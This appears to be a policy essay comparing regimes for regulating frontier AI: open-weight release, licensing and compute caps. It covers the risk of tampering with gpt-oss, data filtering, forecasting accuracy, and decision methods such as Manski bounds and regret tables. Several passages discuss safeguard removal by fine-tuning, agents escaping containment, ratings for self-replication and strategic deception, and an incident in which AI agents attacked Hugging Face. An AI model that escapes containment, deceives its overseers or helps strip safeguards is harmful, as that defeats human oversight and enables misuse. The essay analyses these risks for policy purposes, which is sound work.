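OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers reviewed these tests and agreed that the altered model didn't reach the High level. OpenAI then published the weights.

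The comparison is biased in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same extra training, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them. But they also compared it with a version of o3 that rarely refused, which makes gpt-oss look less dangerous, because a real attacker would have to get past o3's safeguards. The researchers worked for the company that wanted to publish the model, although an outside organisation, SecureBio, ran some of the biology tests with them and got broadly similar results.

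The study's reassuring finding applies to an open model from August 2025, and Kimi K2.6 is well ahead of that model on Epoch's index. AISI's 2026 tests cover newer models, but AISI made no special effort to bring out their full abilities and says it probably underestimated them slightly. The tests are therefore closer to ordinary use than to the worst case. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with a small marginal risk, could eventually make highly dangerous capabilities public, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

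*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* would reserve the most intensive tests, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open models that are more capable than the best closed models. This saves effort when a release duplicates what people can already get. But it is risky as a general rule, because a closed model's safeguards may be the only thing keeping its capabilities from attackers. An open model that matches the closed one could give attackers the same capabilities without those safeguards.

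### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

If users can remove safeguards added after training, a developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. One learned from unfiltered text and the others from text filtered to different degrees. The strongest filter removed about 8% of documents from the main phase of training and 9% from the final phase. The models that best resisted tampering combined filtering with safeguards added after training.

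OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It cut some of the biology material in the training data by about half, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as a similar model without that cut. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because halving general biology material is different from removing specific documents. Results from a model of 6.9 billion parameters also may not apply to open models that are many times larger. And filtering training data does not remove the same information from the internet.

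In the misuse formula, successful filtering lowers s₁, the chance that an attacker with AI help succeeds. If filtering halves the benefit of that help and every available model is filtered, the rate under open release is 20 × (0.0005 + 0.9 × 0.001) = 0.028, not far above the starting case. But one equally capable unfiltered model, published anywhere, could return the rate to 0.046.

### More operators, less monitoring and more scrutiny

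For loss of control, open release probably means more runs and weaker containment, partly because many agents will have no developer watching them. If open release doubled both the number of runs and the chance that containment fails, the rate in the worked case would rise from 0.001 to 0.004 catastrophes a year.

Open release could, however, lower p, the chance that a run includes a serious unauthorised action, because more researchers can study how a model works inside and may discover why it misbehaves. To cancel the fourfold increase, their work would have to cut p by three quarters. That seems a lot to expect, especially as people can keep running old copies after a developer publishes a corrected model. Still, developers of closed models can use the findings too.

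The better reason to expect a modest risk now is that the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones, and so probably easier to contain. This protection is temporary. If agents become dangerous at some level of capability, and open models lag closed ones by four months, then anyone can run dangerous agents about four months after the first company can.

Some tests already suggest that open release conflicts with safe operation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, placed most models in the green zone for self-replication and strategic deception, but put several reasoning models in the yellow zone. It recommended closer monitoring and controlled deployment for the yellow group, but a developer can't guarantee either after publishing the weights. Companies that host open models for customers could do some of the monitoring,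 as Kapoor and colleagues suggest, but they can't see what people run on their own machines.

### The case for open release

If only a few companies control the best models, they decide what everyone else may do with them. They can also withdraw a service that others depend on, or a government can force them to, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026. Nobody can take back a downloaded model. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company, and a scientist can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Kapoor and colleagues add that many products built on one model may all fail together, and that open models allow more variety.

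Open models can help defenders too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

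By this formula, better defences would have to cut attackers' chances of success by 46%, both with and without AI help, to bring the rate under open release back from 0.046 to 0.0248. Only improvements that depend on open models count towards this reduction, because defenders can use closed models under either policy. A reduction that large is easier to imagine for software, where an AI system can find and fix flaws, than for biology, where defence may require new vaccines or better ventilation.

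The evidence for these benefits is uneven. AISI found that, on tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5. Attackers also benefit from the lower price. In a 2023 index cited by Kapoor and colleagues, major open developers tended to be more transparent than closed ones. The Hugging Face case shows that an open model can help in a real emergency, but it is a single case and doesn't show how much damage the model prevented.

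Kapoor and colleagues support the wider claims about innovation and power mainly by reasoning from the properties of open models. They also limit those claims, noting that many scientific questions require the training data as well as the weights, and that open models are unlikely to reduce the power of the few companies that supply advanced chips. The benefits still matter, and a free society may reasonably accept some risk to avoid giving a handful of companies control over a technology that people use for much of their thinking and work.

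In 2025, Ball judged that the benefits of the most advanced open models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but warned that this could change with later models. He also distinguished whether developers should publish the most capable models from whether open models are desirable in general. A rule that restricted only the most dangerous releases would preserve most of the savings, privacy and independence that weaker open models offer. Safety researchers would lose more, because the models they most need to examine are often the ones such a rule would keep closed.

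## Checking the estimates and choosing between regimes

Suppose a legislature receives forecasts of the risk under licensing, a compute cap and open release, and then adopts licensing. Later events can test only the licensing forecast. Nobody will see the same years under the other two regimes, so waiting won't show whether licensing was the best choice. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

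Even the licensing forecast is hard to test. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If two hypothetical forecasts put the chance of a catastrophe in a given year at 1% and 5%, a year without one gives them scores of 0.0001 and 0.0025. But such a year was likely under both forecasts, so it raises the odds in favour of the lower forecast by only about 4% (0.99/0.95). Raising those odds twentyfold would take about 73 years in a row without a catastrophe.

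Legislatures will rarely choose policies at random, so forecasters have to rely on partial checks.

### Checks that work under any policy

A forecaster can predict the steps that lead to harm as well as the harm itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before a vote on a licensing bill, a forecaster predicts that red teams will get past a leading model's safeguards in 5% of attempts if the bill passes and 30% if it fails. Whichever way the vote goes, the forecaster can check one of these predictions within months. If the bill passes and red teams succeed 25% of the time, the forecast of misuse under licensing was probably too low as well.

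Abaluck, who wants forecasts of catastrophe to trigger regulation, would test forecasters on measurable steps towards catastrophe. In one exercise he cites, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model some code that trains a small neural network and asked it to make the training faster. The model sped up the training about 52-fold, compared with fourfold for a skilled human. Forecasters could predict the results of the same exercise on larger networks. Those results would be evidence about how soon AI might accelerate its own development.

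However, accuracy on short-term questions may not show who is right about catastrophe. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists, to forecast long-term threats to humanity. The two groups disagreed sharply about AI. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 of their forecasts that resolved by mid-2025 and finds the groups about equally accurate overall, so the results would not help a regulator decide which group to believe about AI.

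Trials can test both of the options being compared, which enacting a law can't. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did this for access to LLMs. A trial designed for a regulator could randomly assign novices to either a closed model with its safeguards on or an open model with its safeguards removed, then give both groups harmless stand-in tasks. Forecasters would predict each group's success rate beforehand. The results would check their estimates of the effect of keeping weights closed, but not their estimates of how many attackers there are or where attackers would go if refused.

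Computer games allow a cleaner test. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what would have happened. Forecasters who confuse conditional with causal questions should do noticeably worse on the causal ones. A good score would be encouraging, though real governments are much harder to predict than a game with fixed rules.

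### Predicting how people respond to AI policies

Past policies provide another check, because researchers can look up what companies and governments did in response. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict these responses. It contains 1,233 laws, bills, regulations and other policy documents. Human annotators studied 679 cases and recorded who was affected, what they did, and whether they gained or lost. Policies from before 2024 serve as training examples, and later ones as the test.

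The scores below run from 0 to 1. The adoption score averages the model's accuracy on adopted policies and its accuracy on failed ones, so guessing gives 0.5. The other scores are versions of F1, which penalises missed cases and false alarms.

| What the model predicts | Score | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption, from the bill alone | 0.80 | 0.86, using only the jurisdiction |
| Adoption, from the bill and earlier events | 0.89 | 0.86, using only the jurisdiction |
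| Which of 34 kinds of stakeholder the policy affects | 0.39 | 0.30, from a small network trained on past bills |
| Whether it helps or harms each one | 0.77 | 0.39, always giving the commoner answer |
| What each one publicly does | 0.25 | 0.12, assuming that everyone complies |

A bill's jurisdiction predicts its fate better than its text does. Earlier events also help, but the full forecast beats a rule based on jurisdiction alone by only three points. When Le and colleagues gave models only the titles of 329 US bills, the scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.55, barely better than guessing.

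The models did much better at predicting who gains and who loses. A single model asked about all the stakeholders at once scored 0.77, while a simulation with a separate AI agent for each stakeholder scored 0.65. Letting the agents exchange messages for three rounds raised the simulation's score to 0.70. Training a smaller model on the earlier records raised its score from 0.60 to 0.72 on a different set of cases.

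A regulator would probably care most about the last row of the table, because displacement depends on what companies and users do after a rule takes effect. The best model scored only 0.25 on that row, even when it was given each stakeholder's past behaviour.

Some of these scores may also be too high because the models' training data already included the outcomes. The main model's training data supposedly ended in September 2021, yet it correctly answered four of six questions about outcomes from 2023 or later. Le and colleagues have therefore set aside 68 predictions about pending measures to score after the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

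GPS-Bench doesn't score predictions of catastrophe rates or of the size of a policy's effects. A model could correctly predict that a licensing law will hurt chipmakers but be unable to predict whether it will halve the risk of an epidemic.

### AI forecasters against the best humans

Comparing several regimes across many scenarios requires many forecasts. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, while FutureSearch sells AI forecasts that cost a few dollars and take ten minutes.

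The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people on short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup forecasting tournament for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the tournament covers only about four months.

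A more direct comparison came on December 1. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four places in Wilson's individual ranking of people and bots.

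The July result is disputed. Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate how they would do today. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally make and update forecasts as a team. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in the outcome, but the objection is reasonable. Good Judgment also suspects some AI systems of copying the market prices they are shown. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an earlier model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

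Dominus (2026) calculates in *The copier line* that by August 11 none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants had beaten the market price, after correcting for the number of entrants tested. The leading AI system and the superforecasters both came close, so the result doesn't favour either one.

Tests on questions that have already resolved are weaker evidence, because the answer may be in the AI's training data or search results. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by Metaculus, gives this as its reason for doubting several earlier claims of parity.

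None of these results show that AI can compare policies. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's November 2026 post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told the blog that they thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions but expected it to improve gradually. AI could at least make it practical to adjust for many common causes, since a thousand extra forecasts would only add computing costs. At least one company tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

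Forecasts about AI itself have a poor record. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics. The blog lists this among many cases where they underestimated AI progress. Some experts see these cases as one large error that affected many forecasts, so the list may overstate how often the methods fail. A forecaster who underestimates AI progress will probably underestimate the risk under every regime.

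Estimates for unusual policies are even harder to check. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that two AI forecasters gave chances of 1% and 2.2% to a treaty between the US and China to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. The blog's author didn't give up on the treaty, because forecasters have had little testing on long-term or very unusual events. The agreement between the two AIs is also weak evidence, since they may have relied on similar training data and articles.

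### Comparing policies within each scenario

One policy can be clearly safer than another even when the overall risk is uncertain. Suppose the ten-year risk of catastrophe without a licence is between 1% and 5%, and a licence multiplies that risk by between 0.4 and 0.8. (The figures in this and later examples are invented.) With the licence, the risk is between 0.4% and 4%. Because every multiplier is below 1, the licence lowers the risk in every case, by between 0.2 and 3 percentage points. Someone who saw only the two ranges might think the licence could do harm, because the ranges overlap.

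The overlap comes from comparing different worlds, such as a dangerous one with a licence and a safe one without one. Suppose an analyst simulates the two regimes separately, drawing a new baseline risk for each and treating all values in the ranges as equally likely. The licence will appear to raise the risk in about 21% of the comparisons. It will never appear to do so if the analyst uses the same baseline for both regimes.

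The conclusion depends on the multiplier being below 1. In the racing model, a moderate rule that bound only the leading developer made disaster more likely. If the multiplier is equally likely to take any value from 0.4 to 1.2, there is a 25% chance that the licence would raise the risk. Experts who disagree about the baseline should therefore spend most of their time on whether and when the multiplier could exceed 1.

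A policy that lowers risk may still not be worth adopting, because it also has costs. Suppose the licence costs $100 billion over the decade in compliance, delayed products and lost research, and a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion of damage. The licence would then prevent between $20 billion and $300 billion of expected damage. Whatever the multiplier, it costs more than it saves if the baseline risk is 1%, and at least breaks even if the baseline is 5%. Some losses, such as privacy or the freedom to study a model, are hard to price, and people will disagree about how much risk they would accept to avoid them.

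### Bounds on an unknown effect

When forecasters can't agree on an effect, they can work out how large or small it could be. The economist Charles Manski developed a method for this. Write u for the chance that regime R would have led to harm in those futures where governments didn't adopt it. Then

P(H | do(R)) = P(R) P(H | R) + [1 − P(R)] u

Nobody can observe u, but it must lie between 0 and 1. In the warning-state example, governments regulate in 24% of futures, and harm follows in 7% of those. Imposing regulation in every future would therefore give a risk between 1.7% and 77.7%. The same calculation gives a risk between 2.2% and 26.2% with no regulation. The true values, 2.8% and 5.6%, are inside these ranges, but the ranges are too wide to help choose between the regimes.

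The bounds on risk narrow if we assume that regulation never causes a catastrophe that would not have happened anyway. Catastrophe occurs in 3.9% of all futures, so under this assumption the risk is at most 3.9% with regulation everywhere and at least 3.9% with none. Regulation looks clearly better here only because the assumption rules out the possibility that it causes catastrophes.

Stronger assumptions give more precise conclusions that fewer people will believe, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. He and John Pepper applied similar methods to the death penalty. From US murder rates in the 1970s, they could conclude that it increased murder or reduced it, depending on how they assumed states and years could be compared.

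Bounds are more useful when only one part of a forecast is unknown. In the licensing example, a regulator who can't measure displacement can still say that licensing reduces misuse by 0% to 36%, provided the other estimates are right.

### Policies that do tolerably in many scenarios

Robust decision making is a method for finding a policy that does tolerably well across many possible futures. Robert Lempert and colleagues developed it at RAND, and water agencies in the western United States have used it to plan for drought. A simple version measures each policy's regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best available policy in the same scenario.

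The table gives each regime's total cost over ten years in billions of dollars, including expected harm and forgone benefits. "Switching" means attackers and developers move to unregulated models or countries.

| | Danger is distant | Danger is near, little switching | Danger is near, much switching | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 40 | 150 | 360 | 50 |
| Compute cap | 100 | 100 | 420 | 90 |
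| Open release | 10 | 400 | 350 | 300 |

Licensing isn't the best policy in any of these scenarios, but it is never more than $50 billion worse than the best. Open release is best in two of the three and disastrous in the third. A regulator who couldn't put probabilities on the scenarios might reasonably choose licensing.

The result depends on which scenarios the analyst includes, and one far-fetched scenario can decide it. In the full method, the analyst therefore runs a proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, looks for what the bad outcomes have in common, and revises the policy. If licensing fails mainly when developers move abroad, for example, officials could make the strictest rules depend on other countries adopting them too.

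### What better information is worth

A regulator can also wait for more evidence. The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves if the regulator learns something before deciding. Suppose the three scenarios in the table have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Licensing has the lowest expected cost, $137 billion. A regulator who knew the true scenario would choose the best policy for it, for an expected cost of 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 350 = $105 billion. Perfect information is therefore worth 137 − 105 = $32 billion.

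Real studies answer narrower questions. A study that revealed only whether danger was near would be worth $18 billion, because the regulator would choose open release if danger was distant and a compute cap if it was near. A study that revealed only whether the world was in the third scenario would be worth just $2 billion. It could change the choice from licensing to open release, but those two regimes cost almost the same in that scenario. So in this example, displacement isn't the first thing to study, even though it may be very uncertain.

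These values also limit how long the regulator should wait. The regulator should decide without the study of how near danger is if waiting two years for it would cause more than $18 billion of expected harm.

### Are AI risk estimates too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. In their view, these probabilities rest on personal judgement, and stating a judgement as a precise number doesn't make it more reliable. Extinction by AI has no good comparison, so its probability can't be estimated from records of similar events, as insurers do for other risks. Nor does anyone have a theory of AI catastrophe comparable to the well-tested physics that astronomers use to calculate the risk from an asteroid.

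Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's good record on other questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting very rare events. If the true chance of an event is 0.01% and a forecaster says 1%, the estimate is a hundred times too high, but the error worsens the forecaster's expected Brier score by only about 0.0001, which is too little to notice. They also think a government needs a better justification than a contested guess before it restricts what people can do, and they prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible.

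Governments can't avoid judging how large these risks are. A legislature that permits open release because the danger is "speculative" has decided that the risk is low enough to accept. Governments should state the probabilities behind such decisions because that makes the decisions easier to challenge, even though it doesn't make the probabilities accurate. Forecasters can also build an estimate from parts that have evidence behind them. This works better for misuse, where researchers can measure how often models refuse harmful requests and test what novices can do with a model's help, than for loss of control, where nobody knows how often an escaped agent would cause a catastrophe.

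Better forecasters may not remove the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because they think most of the remaining error is chance. The near tie in Wilson's results is consistent with this so far, but we would also expect a near tie if AI were about to overtake the professionals.

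The objection applies only partly to comparisons between regimes. A regulator can estimate the percentage by which a licence would reduce misuse without knowing the number of attackers or the baseline risk. But that percentage is also uncertain, and for loss of control there is little evidence about how much a licence would reduce the risk, or whether it would reduce it at all.

The absolute risk also matters again as soon as a policy has a cost, as the $100 billion licence showed. The regulator doesn't need an exact figure, though. If a policy costs C and multiplies the risk of a catastrophe with damage D by m, it is worth adopting when the baseline risk is above

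C / [D(1 − m)]

For the $100 billion licence with a multiplier of 0.6, this threshold is 2.5% over ten years, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the risk is that high. If a requirement to report AI incidents cost $1 billion over the decade and lowered the risk by a tenth, its threshold would be 0.1%, so someone who puts the risk at 0.2% and someone who puts it at 5% could both support it.
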